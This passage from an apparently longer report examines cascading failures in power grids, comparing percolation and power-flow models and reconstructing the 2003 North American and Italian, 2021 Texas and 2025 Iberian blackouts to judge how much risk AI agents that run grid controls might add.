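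Removing the ten busiest nodes blacked out 72 per cent of demand on average. Removing ten random nodes blacked out 20 per cent, and removing the ten least busy only 5 per cent, so the warning about lightly loaded substations was wrong. The worst kind of attack also differed by measure. A defender using average distances would have protected the nodes on the most shortest paths, one using connectivity loss would have protected the nodes with the most links, and one using the blackout simulation would have protected the nodes that carry the most power.

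On average, the measures rose and fell together, but they matched poorly in individual cases. Across all the simulations in the 40 areas, the correlation between connectivity loss and blackout size was 0.477, so connectivity loss accounts for less than a quarter of the variation in blackout size. For random failures, the correlation was a barely useful 0.21. Many disturbances that cut nodes off from less than a tenth of the generators still caused very large blackouts. Hines and colleagues concluded that connectivity loss roughly predicts the smallest blackout a disturbance can cause but gives little indication of how much larger the blackout may be.

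Ten nodes were at most about 3 per cent of any of these networks. In a single random network, the percolation formula would put the effect of losing 3 per cent of nodes at random at 3 or 4 percentage points, well below the 20 per cent figure. Nodes and demand aren't the same unit, but rerouting evidently makes a grid much more sensitive to moderate damage than percolation implies. Hitting the busiest nodes did more than three times as much harm as hitting random ones. But an agent doesn't need skill to hit busy nodes if its job is to manage the busiest substations, because that is where it will make its mistakes.

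LaRocca, Johansson and colleagues (2013) object in *Topological Performance Measures as Surrogates for Physical Flow Models* that the comparison covered only two topological measures and used the DC approximation as its benchmark instead of a full model of alternating current. The DC approximation is a better standard than a map of the network, but it assumes steady voltages and ignores reactive power, the part of the flow that sustains voltage without delivering energy.

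Distance can still matter even though failures can jump. In *Vulnerability and co-susceptibility determine the size of network cascades*, Yang, Nishikawa and Motter (2017) found that line failures in their model of the Texas grid are correlated. These correlations define "often surprisingly large" groups of lines that tend to fail in the same cascade. The groups depend on how power reroutes, so lines in the same group needn't be neighbours.

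In *Small vulnerable sets determine large network cascades in power grids* (2018), the same three physicists estimated how likely each line in the United States and southern Canada was to fail in a cascade. They called the lines above a given likelihood the vulnerable set, which turned out to be a small fraction of the network. According to a review of the field by Valdez and colleagues, the power lost in a cascade depends on how far the initial failure is from this set, both on the map and in number of links. If so, the number of errors an AI agent makes is a poor measure of the danger, because a thousand errors far from the vulnerable lines could matter less than two close to them. A small set is also easier for a grid company to watch and reinforce, though an attacker who could identify it would have fewer lines to target.

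### Coupling a grid to its controls

A control system is meant to detect and relieve overloads, but percolation models leave out this benefit. Korkali, Veneman and their colleagues tested how much difference this makes in a study whose final version appeared in *Scientific Reports* in 2017.

The study first tested the power grid alone, removing nodes at random from a model of the Polish grid with 2,383 nodes and 2,886 links and from four artificial networks of the same size. In a simple contagion model, a node failed when the failed share of its neighbours passed a randomly chosen limit. In the power-flow model, electricity rerouted and overloaded lines tripped. Both models ranked the five networks in nearly the same order, so a network's layout does help predict how robust it is. Square lattices were the most fragile, the Polish grid was only slightly better, and scale-free networks were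 the most robust.

The Polish grid was much more vulnerable in the power-flow model than in the contagion model. But in the power-flow model, its chance of surviving fell gradually as the initial damage grew, without the sharp threshold seen in the contagion model. For a single grid, then, realistic physics makes large failures easier to start, but their probability rises more gradually than percolation theory predicts.

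Korkali and colleagues then added a communication network, which they made by copying the grid's layout and randomly rewiring 10 per cent of the link ends, because cables and power lines cover the same territory but not in exactly the same way. They connected a fraction q of the grid's nodes to their counterparts in the communication network and varied q, the coupling strength, from 0 to 1. For the main comparison, they removed 5 per cent of the nodes, about 119, at random. They estimated each chance of survival from 1,000 such trials.

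One of the four models followed the percolation rules. In the other three, called smart grids, a control centre collected readings once a minute from every node it could reach. It then calculated the smallest cuts in supply and demand that would relieve the overloads, and ordered them. The three smart grids differed in how failures in the power grid affected its controls, and vice versa.

| Model | What a local power failure does to the controls | What a control failure does to the local grid | Effect of more coupling |
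|---|---|---|---|
| Topological | Disables links in the other network | Disables links in the other network | Harmful |
| Ideal smart grid | Nothing, because the controls have reliable batteries | Does not arise | Helpful |
| Non-ideal smart grid | May disable them; the more load the site sheds, the higher the chance | The site keeps running, but the control centre can't see or adjust it | Helpful |
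| Vulnerable smart grid | As in the non-ideal grid | Supply and demand at the site shut down at once | Harmful |

In every case the best coupling strength was either 0 or 1. The topological model and the vulnerable smart grid did best with no coupling, and the other two did best with every node connected. The results still differed when Korkali's team gave the four artificial networks their own communication systems. Full coupling made all five networks weaker under the topological rules and stronger in the non-ideal smart grid. The non-ideal result is the most informative because the two networks there depend on each other. A blackout can disable the controls, and losing the controls lets the blackout grow. Coupling still helped, because early intervention stopped more failures than the extra dependence caused.

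A smart grid with a coupling strength of 0 has no control centre, so the experiment makes coupling look better by comparing coordinated control with none. It doesn't show that a grid with several independent means of control would gain by moving them all onto one network. Coupling did harm the vulnerable grid, but only slightly when the team averaged the load remaining after each trial. The team also considered that grid unrealistic, since industry standards aim to prevent this kind of dependence.

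When a company hands control to an AI agent, the first thing to ask is whether the equipment keeps running if the agent crashes or loses its connection. The same condition separates the vulnerable grid from the non-ideal one. A pump that holds its last setting, or reverts to a simple local controller, corresponds to the non-ideal grid, where more control is an advantage. If the pump stops whenever the agent does, each new installation adds another way for a software fault to cause a physical failure. A company can also lose its fallback over the years without deciding to, for instance if it stops maintaining the local controls because the agent has made them seem unnecessary.

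None of the four models includes a controller that keeps running but makes wrong decisions. The control centre in the smart grids may get no data from part of the network, but the readings it does get are accurate and its orders are the best available. A moderately capable agent might misread an overload and order the wrong generator to cut back. This could be worse than giving no order, and good connections would carry the bad order further. The finding that coupling helps therefore depends on competent control, which a moderately capable agent may not provide.

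### What the network theorists reply

The physicists who developed the percolation theory have accepted much of this criticism. Some of them co-wrote the review by Valdez and colleagues, which states that the original model "cannot be directly applied" to a power grid and its control system, a pair the original paper used only as an illustration. In a real grid, deliberately splitting the network can even stop a cascade.

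Their review also offers a way to reconcile the results. If a broken controller never disables the equipment it controls, adding controllers can only make the grid more robust. If it does, robustness falls as coupling rises, as percolation theory predicts. On this view, the theory describes one kind of link correctly, and the dispute is about how common that kind is. Valdez and colleagues add that control-system failures have often played a crucial part in real blackouts, which suggests that the harmful kind of link also exists in real grids.

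The theorists can also point to laboratory experiments with superconducting layers. Current in those layers reroutes around a failed spot, much as it does in a grid, yet two thermally coupled layers still lose their superconductivity abruptly. Rerouting by itself therefore doesn't rule out an abrupt collapse. But the apparatus has no equivalent of a control centre that could reduce the load on a spot before it fails, so it is closer to the vulnerable smart grid than to the ideal one.

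### Putting the Polish grid into the percolation formula

None of these papers makes the following check, but it takes only a few lines. The Polish grid's mean degree is twice its number of links divided by its number of nodes:

2 × 2,886 / 2,383 = 2.42

For two fully coupled random networks, the critical surviving fraction of nodes is 2.4554 divided by the mean degree. For the Polish grid and a communication network of the same density, this comes to 1.014, or more than 100 per cent of the nodes. Taken literally, the formula implies that the pair would collapse before anything had failed.

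The obvious explanation is that a grid is not a random network. In a random network with this mean degree, about 12 per cent of nodes lie outside the giant component from the start, including 9 per cent that have no links at all. The calculated cascade begins with these nodes. The Polish grid has none of them, because substations are built to be connected. The formula also assumes that the two networks have unrelated layouts, but communication networks partly follow the grid, which limits how far failures cascade back and forth between them.

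Real grids also lie in the range where the formula is most sensitive. *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks*, by Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht, gives data for two neighbouring grids in the southeastern United States, with mean degrees of 2.40 and 2.91. In the random-network model, a coupled pair as sparse as the first would collapse without any initial damage, while a pair like the second could lose almost 16 per cent of its nodes before collapsing, a wide gap for a difference of about 0.5 in mean degree. A real grid's safety margin therefore can't be worked out by putting its mean degree into the formula, and any argument about AI risk that applies the formula's thresholds to a real country is weakly supported. This doesn't show that real grids are safe.

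### When extra links absorb the strain

Besides allowing control, coupling lets neighbouring networks absorb some of each other's excess load. Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht measured this effect with a sandpile model, in which grains of sand stand for load. They dropped grains on randomly chosen nodes. When the number of grains on a node reached its number of links, the node toppled and passed one grain along each link, which could topple its neighbours in turn. A small share of the moving grains disappeared, so that the network didn't fill up.

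In the sandpile model, each toppling causes about one more on average, so the branching ratio is close to 1 by construction and the model is always at the edge of a runaway cascade. Cascade sizes follow a power law in which a cascade a hundred times as large is only about ten times as rare. Blackout records show a broadly similar pattern, and some researchers have conjectured that grids move towards this edge on their own, for example because companies use up spare capacity as demand grows. The sandpile model assumes that the system is at this edge, so its results can't be evidence that real grids are.

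The main simulations used two networks of 2,000 nodes each, with three links per node inside each network, and varied the fraction of nodes that also had a link to the other network. Raising this fraction from 0.0005 to 0.075, or from about one connecting link to about 150, made a cascade that toppled more than half of one network 70 per cent less likely. Adding more links raised the risk again, partly because load diverted to the other network came back. Simulations on the real layouts of the two southeastern grids, which have only eight links between them, showed the same initial benefit.

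Adding links between the two networks benefited each one individually but made the largest system-wide cascades bigger, mainly because the links let the networks carry more load in total. When the researchers kept capacity the same by replacing internal links with external ones, the largest cascades hardly grew. The increase from adding links was fairly small, roughly in line with the added capacity. Even so, two grid companies could each sensibly decide to connect and together make the worst cascades slightly larger.

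The companies may not agree on how many links to build. When one network had three internal links per node and the other four, the smaller-capacity network did best with about 5 per cent of nodes connected and the larger one with about 30 per cent. The larger network caused bigger cascades in the smaller one than it received, which gives each side a reason to expand. Small cascades, unlike large ones, became steadily more frequent as links increased. A company that judged its connections by the number of minor incidents would therefore cut them, and would then face more large cascades.

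As its authors acknowledge, the model passes load only to neighbours and leaves out the physical laws that make real failures spread to distant parts of a grid. Its figures are therefore no guide to how many power lines to build between two countries.

### A billion double failures in Europe

Titz, Kaiser and colleagues (2026) ran the largest and most recent of these simulations in *Cascading Failures and Critical Infrastructures in Future Renewable European Power Systems*, to examine how the risk of cascades might change as Europe gives up fossil fuels. *Joule* published the final version on 4 December 2026. The researchers started from a grid that satisfied the N-1 rule and disconnected every possible pair of circuits, one pair at a time, for every three-hour period in a year. That came to about 1.1 billion double failures for each level of carbon emissions. After each one, they recalculated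 the flows, removed every overloaded line, and repeated this until the overloads stopped or the grid split.

A split is dangerous because one piece may be left with too much power and another with too little. The frequency of the alternating current then starts to change, at a rate of

50 × P / (2E) hertz per second,

where P is the imbalance in gigawatts and E is the energy stored in spinning machinery, in gigawatt-seconds. Heavy rotors in conventional power stations hold most of this energy, known as inertia, and it slows the change. Titz and colleagues assumed that a piece of the grid blacks out completely if its frequency changes faster than 1 hertz per second, because emergency measures may then be too slow.

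In the reference case, which resembles the system of 2022, the stored energy for the whole grid never fell below 367 gigawatt-seconds. With zero emissions, it could fall to 180. If the grid suddenly lost 10 gigawatts of imports with 367 gigawatt-seconds stored, its frequency would change by 0.68 hertz per second, and it would survive by this standard. With 180 stored, the same loss would change the frequency by 1.39 hertz per second and black out the whole grid.

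Across all the simulations, blackouts were about ten times as frequent with zero emissions as in the reference case. The most severe, with more than 80 per cent of demand unserved, were about a hundred times as frequent, though still rare. Longer distances between wind farms and cities made cascades more likely, and lower inertia made it harder for the grid to survive a split. These figures assume that Europe builds no new transmission lines, so they show the risk of one way of decarbonising and are not a forecast. Adding inertia, at about €1.1 billion a year, would return the risk of the most severe blackouts to the reference level. Reinforcing lines for less than €2.5 billion a year would do the same, provided the new capacity wasn't used for extra trade.

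The results partly support the network theorists' approach. The grid's layout mainly determined where it split, and several of the common splits resembled real ones from 2003, 2006 and 2021. But the severity of the blackout depended on inertia and on where the power was coming from, which a map of links can't show. Many of the most critical lines were in densely connected areas rather than at obvious bottlenecks such as the Alps or the Pyrenees.

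Either a small part of the grid went dark or nearly all of it did, with few blackouts in between. This resembles the all-or-nothing collapse in percolation theory, but the cause is different. If the main body of the grid can't hold its frequency, the smaller pieces usually can't either, because their imbalances tend to be larger for their size. The method may also explain part of the pattern. Titz and colleagues removed all overloaded lines at once, and Valdez and colleagues note that models which do this tend to produce blackouts of two distinct sizes, while models which remove lines one at a time produce a continuous range. Whether a real grid collapses this abruptly may therefore depend on details of timing that a simulation on this scale leaves out.

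The team also simplified the grid to make a billion cases manageable, merging Europe's substations into 600 nodes and using the DC approximation. Miguel de Simón Martín, an electrical engineer at the University of León, told SMC España for *La transición hacia las energías limpias en Europa podría aumentar el riesgo* (2026) that this rules out any analysis of unstable voltages, which mattered in the Iberian blackout of April 2025. A grid can therefore look safe in all billion cases and still fail in a way the model leaves out.

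The study also doesn't estimate how often two circuits fail together. Its probabilities all assume that two have already failed, and it gives every pair equal weight. A fallen tree and an unrelated equipment fault are very unlikely to coincide, and the N-1 rule relies on that. Software that controls many circuits weakens that assumption, because one faulty instruction could open two of them in the same minute. An AI agent could do this without understanding the grid, but it would need access to both circuits, and the pair would have to be one that matters at that hour.

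## How did the large blackouts spread from one system to another?

Titz and colleagues simulated about a billion cases in which two circuits fail together. Official investigators have reconstructed four real blackouts in enough detail to check how the failures spread within each grid, whether they crossed into other sectors, and whether they then spread back to the grid. In August 2003, power lines touching trees in Ohio started a blackout that reached New York and Ontario. Six weeks later, two lines touching trees in Switzerland started one that covered nearly all of Italy. The Texas blackouts of February 2021 began with extreme cold, and the collapse in Spain and Portugal in April 2025 began with high voltage.

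### United States and Canada, August 2003

August 14, 2003 was a hot day in Ohio, but not an exceptional one. Demand on the network of FirstEnergy, the utility that served Cleveland and Akron, peaked at 12,165 megawatts, below the record of 13,299. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force concluded in its *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) that just before 15:05 the grid could still have withstood any one of more than 800 possible failures, as the N-1 rule requires. But it had little margin. Two large generating units near Cleveland were already out of service, and a third had shut down at 13:31. FirstEnergy had also never done the studies that would have shown how close the area was to a voltage problem.

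By 15:05 FirstEnergy's operators had also lost their alarms without knowing it. The software that alerted them when equipment changed state had stalled shortly after 14:14 while processing an event, and new data piled up behind it. The computer running it failed at 14:41. A backup took over automatically, but it also took on the stalled program and failed 13 minutes later. The IT staff, alerted by an automatic page, restarted the first computer, checked that its programs were running and believed they had solved the problem. They didn't ask the control room whether alarms were coming through, and nobody there mentioned the alarms to them until 15:42.

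The system did not warn FirstEnergy's operators that its alarms had failed, so they took the lack of alarms to mean that nothing was wrong. Most of the system's other functions kept collecting accurate readings and sending them to neighbouring companies. An operator who knew about the fault could have checked the screens by hand, though a screen sometimes took 59 seconds to refresh. When the neighbouring utility AEP called at 14:32 about a line that had briefly disconnected, FirstEnergy's operator had no record of it and dismissed the report.

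A regional coordinator, MISO, was supposed to provide a second check. That afternoon an analyst there switched off the automatic trigger for the software that estimates the state of the grid, corrected a data error, forgot to switch the trigger back on and went to lunch. After colleagues noticed, the software still couldn't find a solution, because it treated a line in southern Ohio as working when a tree had put it out of action. MISO's tools were effectively out of use from 12:15 until 16:04, for reasons unrelated to the fault at FirstEnergy.

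Meanwhile three of FirstEnergy's 345-kilovolt lines touched trees and disconnected. The first failed at 15:05:41 while carrying 44 per cent of its rated load, the second at 15:32:03 with 88 per cent, and the third at 15:41:35 with 93 per cent. The Task Force found that all three failed because the trees were too tall, and that none was carrying more than its limit. Each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines, as is typical of a cascade, but FirstEnergy's neglect of tree trimming had left all three lines exposed to the same fault, so the early stage was partly a common-cause failure.

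Smaller lines then overloaded and failed one after another. At 16:05:57 a fourth large line, called Sammis-Star, disconnected, and after that the cascade could not be stopped. The line disconnected without touching a tree. Its protective relay, a device that disconnects a line when it detects a fault, measured high current and low voltage and reacted as if there were a short circuit. Over the next few minutes, relays on many other lines did the same, which protected those lines but shifted their load onto others.

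By 16:13 more than 508 generating units at 265 power stations had shut down. The blackout affected about 50 million people and 61,800 megawatts of demand. Some parts of the United States had no power for four days, and parts of Ontario had rolling power cuts for more than a week. Anderson and Bell (2012) estimated in *Lights Out* that the blackout caused about 90 extra deaths in New York City alone.

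Because the alarms failed, the operators lost most of the hour between the first tree contact and the loss of the Sammis-Star line, when they could still have acted. The alarm failure itself didn't disconnect anything. The Task Force calculated that cutting off 1,500 megawatts of customer demand around Cleveland and Akron before 16:05:57 would have prevented the wider blackout. It is less certain that working alarms would have led anyone to do so. FirstEnergy had no automatic load-shedding scheme and hadn't trained its operators properly for emergencies. Under the rules, they had 30 minutes to make the grid secure again after losing a line, and the second line failed after 26.

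In the 2003 blackout, failure spread from computing to electricity, but the two systems didn't keep making each other's failures worse. FirstEnergy's alarm software stalled before any of the company's lines had touched a tree, and investigators traced the fault to the software's own processing. Once the grid had failed, the effects spread to other systems. Cleveland's water pumps, for example, stopped for lack of electricity, but the water failure didn't make the blackout any larger.

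### Italy, September 2003

At 3 a.m. on Sunday 28 September 2003, Italy was importing about a quarter of its electricity, mostly over lines through the Alps. Foreign power was cheap at night, and Italian companies were using some 3,500 megawatts to pump water uphill into reservoirs for use the next day. The *Final Report of the Investigation Committee on the 28 September 2003 Blackout* (2004) by UCTE, the association that then represented grid operators in continental Europe, concludes that the system met the N-1 rule, but that the Swiss part was close to its limits and met the rule only with help from Italy.

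At 03:01 a heavily loaded Swiss line, the Lukmanier, discharged into a tree and disconnected. Operators couldn't reconnect it because the phase angle between its ends had grown to 42 degrees, and a safety device blocks reconnection at such angles to protect nearby generators. The power it had been carrying shifted to other lines, loading a second Swiss line, the San Bernardino, to about 110 per cent of its capacity. The San Bernardino could carry that load for roughly 15 minutes before overheating and sagging too low.

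The Swiss operators didn't know about the 15-minute limit. Ten minutes after the first failure, their coordination centre phoned Rome and asked Italy to reduce its imports by 300 megawatts, which took Italy another ten minutes. The effective remedy was to stop the Italian pumps, which would have freed more than ten times as much. The same two lines had failed together once, in September 2000, and the Swiss, French and Italian operators had then agreed to warn each other by fax if either line was in trouble, but this time nobody sent the fax. At 03:25 the second line sagged into a tree, and within about 12 seconds the remaining connections had overloaded and cut Italy off from the rest of Europe.

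Italy could have survived the loss of its imports. UCTE's figures allow a rough account of why it didn't:

| | Megawatts |
|---|---|
| Imports lost at separation | 6,600 |
| Italian generation lost in the next two and a half minutes | 7,500 |
| Demand that automatic systems cut off | 10,900 |
| Help from remaining generators and from the natural fall in demand | 1,400 |
| Shortfall at the end | 1,900 |

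The automatic load shedding removed far more demand than Italy had been importing, but generators were disconnecting at the same time. Some disconnected because the voltage had collapsed during the 12 seconds before separation, and others because turbines tripped or exhaust gases overheated. The load shedding couldn't restore the balance between supply and demand, as Berizzi (2004) also found in *The Italian 2003 blackout*. The frequency kept falling, and when it reached 47.5 hertz, the power stations still running shut down to prevent damage.

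In a similar separation in May 1993, most of Italy lost its connection to the rest of the European grid and was 4,100 megawatts short, but automatic load shedding held the frequency at about 48.8 hertz. The deficit was smaller than in 2003, but UCTE considers the main difference to be that Italy didn't have the same voltage and synchronism problems.

#### Did power and communications bring each other down?

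Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues introduced their model of interdependent networks with an account of this blackout in which failed power stations disabled parts of a communication network, and those losses shut down more power stations. The official investigation doesn't support that account.

UCTE names four main reasons: the failure to reconnect the first line, the slow and inadequate response to the overload on the second, the instability as Italy separated, and the way companies kept trees clear of lines. None involves a broken telecoms link. The investigators also sorted the shutdowns of large generating units by cause, using categories such as turbine faults, low voltage and low frequency. The timing is also hard to reconcile with a loop between the grid and telecoms, because Italy collapsed two and a half minutes after separation. That left little time for telecoms equipment to exhaust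 its batteries and for the effects to return to the grid.

Telecoms failures followed about three hours later. At 06:31 the national control centre in Rome stopped receiving data from the grid around Florence and north of Rome, because a telecoms network that carried the data had failed. From 08:50 it also lost data from the Naples and Palermo areas, in places until early afternoon. Staff went to substations and operated the switches there. UCTE judged that the first loss of data didn't delay the restoration much, but found that the later ones made it harder to coordinate. So there was a loop between power and communications in Italy, but it affected the restoration, unlike the loop in network models where each loss immediately causes another.

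Investigators also disagreed about responsibility. The Swiss energy office argued in *SFOE report underscores need for binding electricity trading regulations* that the line failures were only the trigger and that Italy had responded too slowly. AEEG and CRE (2004), the Italian and French regulators, ran their own inquiry after complaining that the Swiss office had withheld information. UCTE placed the trigger in Switzerland, beyond the Italian operators' control. The Swiss account begins with the same tree, and the dispute is mostly about what people should have done in the 24 minutes between the two line failures.

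The blackout covered the mainland and Sicily, and the last customers waited more than 18 hours for power. Press reports linked a handful of deaths to it. It began before dawn on a mild Sunday, when few people were in lifts or in surgery, so the low toll isn't a good guide to how many people the same failure would kill on a winter weekday.

### Texas, February 2021

The Texan case is the best evidence for a true loop between sectors. An organisation called ERCOT operates a separate grid for most of Texas, with only small connections to neighbouring grids. Between 8 and 20 February 2021, severe cold covered the state and much of the surrounding region. According to *Making the Grid More Climate-Resilient* (2021), the law firm Mayer Brown's summary of the official inquiry, the cold and freezing rain affected 1,045 generating units across Texas and the south-central United States.

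*The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), from a joint inquiry by NERC and the federal energy regulator, FERC, reports that an average of 34,000 megawatts of generation was out of action in ERCOT's area for more than two days. That is nearly half of ERCOT's highest winter demand that year. Operators across the region deliberately cut off 23,418 megawatts of customer demand, 20,000 of it on ERCOT's orders, in the largest such event in American history. More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power, some for four days, according to American City & County's *Federal report highlights Texas grid failures*.

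These cuts prevented a worse blackout. In the early hours of 15 February, the frequency of the Texan grid fell below 59.4 hertz, against a normal 60, and stayed there for 4 minutes and 23 seconds. ERCOT estimated that after nine minutes below that level, generators would have begun to disconnect automatically and the whole grid could have gone down. Unlike in the two blackouts of 2003, the grid never collapsed, and most people who lost power did so because an operator chose to cut them off.

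Gas was the largest source of electricity in Texas, and the gas industry needs electricity for wells, processing plants and compressors. As wells and pipes froze, the state's gas production fell by almost half within days, and some power stations ran short of fuel. ERCOT then told local utilities to cut off customers. Some of those customers were gas facilities, because most gas producers and processors had never registered as essential users that should keep their power. Cutting them off reduced the gas supply further, which put more power stations at risk.

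#### How strong was the loop?

Preliminary findings that the two agencies published in September 2021 make it possible to estimate this roughly. Frozen equipment caused 44.2 per cent of the generator failures and fuel problems caused 31.4 per cent. Loss of electricity at wells and other gas facilities accounted for 21.5 per cent of the fall in gas production, whereas freezing and bad weather accounted for 43.3 per cent. If all the fuel problems came from gas production, and in proportion to it, then the share of generator failures that came round the loop was

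0.314 × 0.215 = 0.068, or about 7 per cent.

When the branching ratio is below 1, it equals the share of all failures that earlier failures caused, so the loop had an average ratio of about 0.07 and made the total damage only about 7 per cent larger. The figure could be too high, because it counts some fuel problems that didn't involve gas, as well as gas facilities that lost power when ice brought down their lines. It could also be too low for the worst hours, because it averages over almost two weeks and counts every generator equally. But the loop would have needed to be many times stronger to sustain itself. A common-cause failure overwhelmed the grid when the same cold disabled hundreds of generators and gas wells at once, and the loop then made it worse.

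Failures spread to water systems as well. Pumps and treatment works lost power, pipes burst, and by 19 February these failures had affected the water supplies of more than 14 million Texans. Here too, the cold and the power cuts both caused damage, so it is hard to say how much of it spread from the power system to the water system.

The Texas health department eventually attributed 246 deaths to the storm, most of them from hypothermia. BuzzFeed News estimated that 702 more people than expected died that week, with a range of 426 to 978. An official count includes only deaths that someone recorded as storm-related, so it can easily miss a person with heart disease who dies in a cold house. An excess-death estimate includes such cases but has a wide margin of error. Neither figure separates deaths due to the power cuts from those the cold would have caused anyway. By either count this was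 a disaster, even though the cuts lasted days rather than weeks.

### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* describes the morning as typical for spring in south-western Spain, with plenty of solar power, falling prices and exports of up to 5 gigawatts.

Reactive power sustains voltage, which falls when a grid has too little of it, as happened in Italy, and rises when there is too much. Lightly loaded lines tend to produce a surplus, which must be absorbed by generators, customers' equipment, or coils installed for the purpose, called shunt reactors. Generators disconnect to protect themselves when they detect dangerously high voltage. If a generator was absorbing reactive power when it disconnected, the voltage rises further, and other generators may then disconnect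 for the same reason.

On 28 April 2025, voltages began to vary noticeably from 10:30, according to the *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) by ENTSO-E, the current association of European grid operators. In the half hour before the blackout, power began to swing back and forth across the grid. Spanish and French operators damped the swings using an agreed procedure, but this reduced the power carried by some lines and so raised the voltage. The voltage was still within the permitted range. However, Spain permits up to 435 kilovolts on its main lines, compared with 420 in Portugal, and this higher limit is close to the level at which generators disconnect.

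The collapse then took less than half a minute:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 megawatts of generation disconnect near Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 megawatts disconnect near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 megawatts disconnect in Segovia, Seville and other provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Frequency falls, and Iberia loses step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |

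The first loss was about 1.4 per cent of Spanish demand, which a grid of that size should absorb easily if the only problem is a shortage of power. The automatic defences in Spain and Portugal, like those in Italy in 2003, respond to falling frequency by disconnecting customers. They worked in 2025 but couldn't stop the collapse, because the underlying problem was too much voltage, and disconnected customers no longer help hold voltage down by absorbing reactive power. Digital Substation, a trade publication, puts the whole cascade at about 90 seconds and the lost demand at 25,638 megawatts in Spain and 5,900 in Portugal, which was all the demand in both countries.

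Small generators may also have contributed. The panel estimated that many units below 1 megawatt, such as solar panels on houses, disconnected as the voltage rose. Nearby homes then drew more power from the main grid, which changed the flows so that some of the main lines carried less power. Grid operators have little direct data on such panels, and the evidence that they disconnected came partly from a company that makes inverters, the devices that connect them to the grid.

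#### The grid operator against the generators

Red Eléctrica, which runs the Spanish grid, blamed conventional power stations for failing to control voltage as the rules required. The large power companies replied that Red Eléctrica had scheduled too few stations that could control voltage. ENTSO-E's panel declined to assign liability, and its findings partly support both sides.

The panel found that some conventional generators broke a rule that their reactive power should match the required value at least 75 per cent of the time. Power Magazine adds that some appeared to be using the manufacturer's default settings. Many generators also had protection settings that broke the requirements or didn't suit the grid.

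But the rules set no financial penalty for poor performance and no deadline for a generator to respond. The Spanish system required wind and solar plants to run at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage. Red Eléctrica's staff switched its shunt reactors by hand. They had disconnected some earlier, when the swings pushed the voltage down, and at 12:32 only about 58 per cent of the reactor capacity was connected, with no time to add the rest.

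Bialek (2026), in slides posted by Cambridge's business school, lists failings on both sides and notes that only ten conventional stations were providing dynamic voltage support, few of them in the south. Bialek also insists that the rise in voltage was not unexpected. This seems to conflict with the "perfect storm of multiple factors" that ENTSO-E's president described to Euronews (2026), but both can be right. Many weaknesses had to coincide, but most of them were permanent features of the Spanish grid, so they were bound to coincide often. The voltage varied from day to day.

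The sequence of events is well established, but the panel's membership and gaps in its data make the division of blame less certain. According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, the panel's members came from grid operators, coordination centres and regulators. They included an expert from Red Eléctrica but none from a generating company, although operators from two unaffected countries led the work. Some Spanish companies had also failed to supply data by the time of the panel's first report.

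The blackout affected around 60 million people, according to heise online's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal followed unusual fluctuations*. Trains stopped between stations, card payments failed, and mobile networks gradually lost service over the afternoon as their batteries ran down. These failures followed the grid's collapse, so they can't have helped cause it. Press reports linked at least seven deaths in Spain and one in Portugal to the outage, including several from a home generator's fumes.

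### The four blackouts compared

| Blackout | Trigger | State of the grid beforehand | First failure to collapse | Links with other sectors | Automation and missing information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America, 2003 | Small: a line touching a tree | Within the rules, with little margin | 67 minutes | One way: a software fault hampered grid operators, and the blackout stopped water pumps | Alarms failed silently; relays reacted to overloads as if to short circuits |
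| Italy, 2003 | Small: a line touching a tree | Within the rules, with Swiss lines near their limits | 26 minutes | One way during the collapse; lost telecoms then hampered repairs | Operators didn't know how long a line could stand an overload |
| Texas, 2021 | Large: days of extreme cold | Under severe strain | No collapse, but days of deliberate cuts | A loop between gas and electricity, much weaker than the cold itself | Utilities didn't know which gas sites to spare |
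| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | Small: 1.4 per cent of Spanish demand | Ordinary demand, but high and unsteady voltage | About 90 seconds | One way: trains, payments and phones failed afterwards | Staff switched reactors by hand; many generators had unsuitable protection settings |

Three of the four triggers were small. The JRC, the European Commission's research centre, found the same pattern in its review of the 2003 blackouts, where a trivial event such as a tree contact combined with existing problems. This supports the part of the AI argument that a trigger needn't be sophisticated. An agent that disconnected the wrong line in Ohio at 15:05 would have done as much harm as the tree. But the harm also depended on the untrimmed trees, the missing generators and the frozen alarms, and on most days the same mistake would have gone unnoticed. In 2000, for example, the two Swiss lines failed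 together without blacking out Italy.

The evidence for spread between sectors is much weaker. In every case, failures spread quickly within the electricity grid and then to services that needed power. Texas is the only case where they clearly spread back to the grid while the emergency was growing, and this loop seems to have added modestly to the damage the cold had already done. Four cases can't rule out a stronger loop elsewhere, but these were among the largest blackouts on record in rich countries, so we would expect to see more sign of strong loops between sectors if they were common.

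Missing information contributed to all four blackouts, and it is also how a moderately capable AI agent would most easily contribute to a similar one. FirstEnergy's operators trusted a system that had stopped working, and Texan utilities worked from incomplete lists of essential customers. Neither error disconnected a power line by itself. An agent that summarised alarms for a control room, or kept such a list up to date, could make the same errors without permission to operate a switch.

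More automation could sometimes have helped, however. In Spain, people had to switch the reactors by hand, and they had about 20 seconds to do it during the final collapse. Operators had an hour in Ohio and 24 minutes in Switzerland, and a tool that reliably showed them what was happening might have been enough.

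## What stops a cascade, and could recovery fail as well?

All four blackouts stopped spreading. Most of the eastern American grid kept running in 2003, and in 2025 France lost power only briefly, in a small area near the Spanish border. Full supply returned within days, except in Ontario, where it took a little over a week. For a cascade to go uncontained, both the barriers that limit its spread and the repairs that follow would have to fail.

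### Relays act first

A protective relay acts within a fraction of a second, without instruction from a control room. A common type divides the voltage on a line by the current, because a low result usually means a short circuit nearby. But if the voltage falls to 80 per cent of normal while the current doubles, the result falls to 40 per cent of its usual value, and the relay may disconnect a line that has no fault. This is why the Sammis-Star line in Ohio disconnected in 2003, which widened the blackout.

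A generator that disconnects at a dangerous voltage helps recovery because it can run again the same evening. If it stays connected, it might keep the grid running, or it might need months of repairs. Spain's competition regulator, the CNMC, explains in its *Informe de recomendaciones y medidas incidente* that insulation on a 400-kilovolt grid should withstand 420 kilovolts indefinitely but may degrade if the voltage stays higher.

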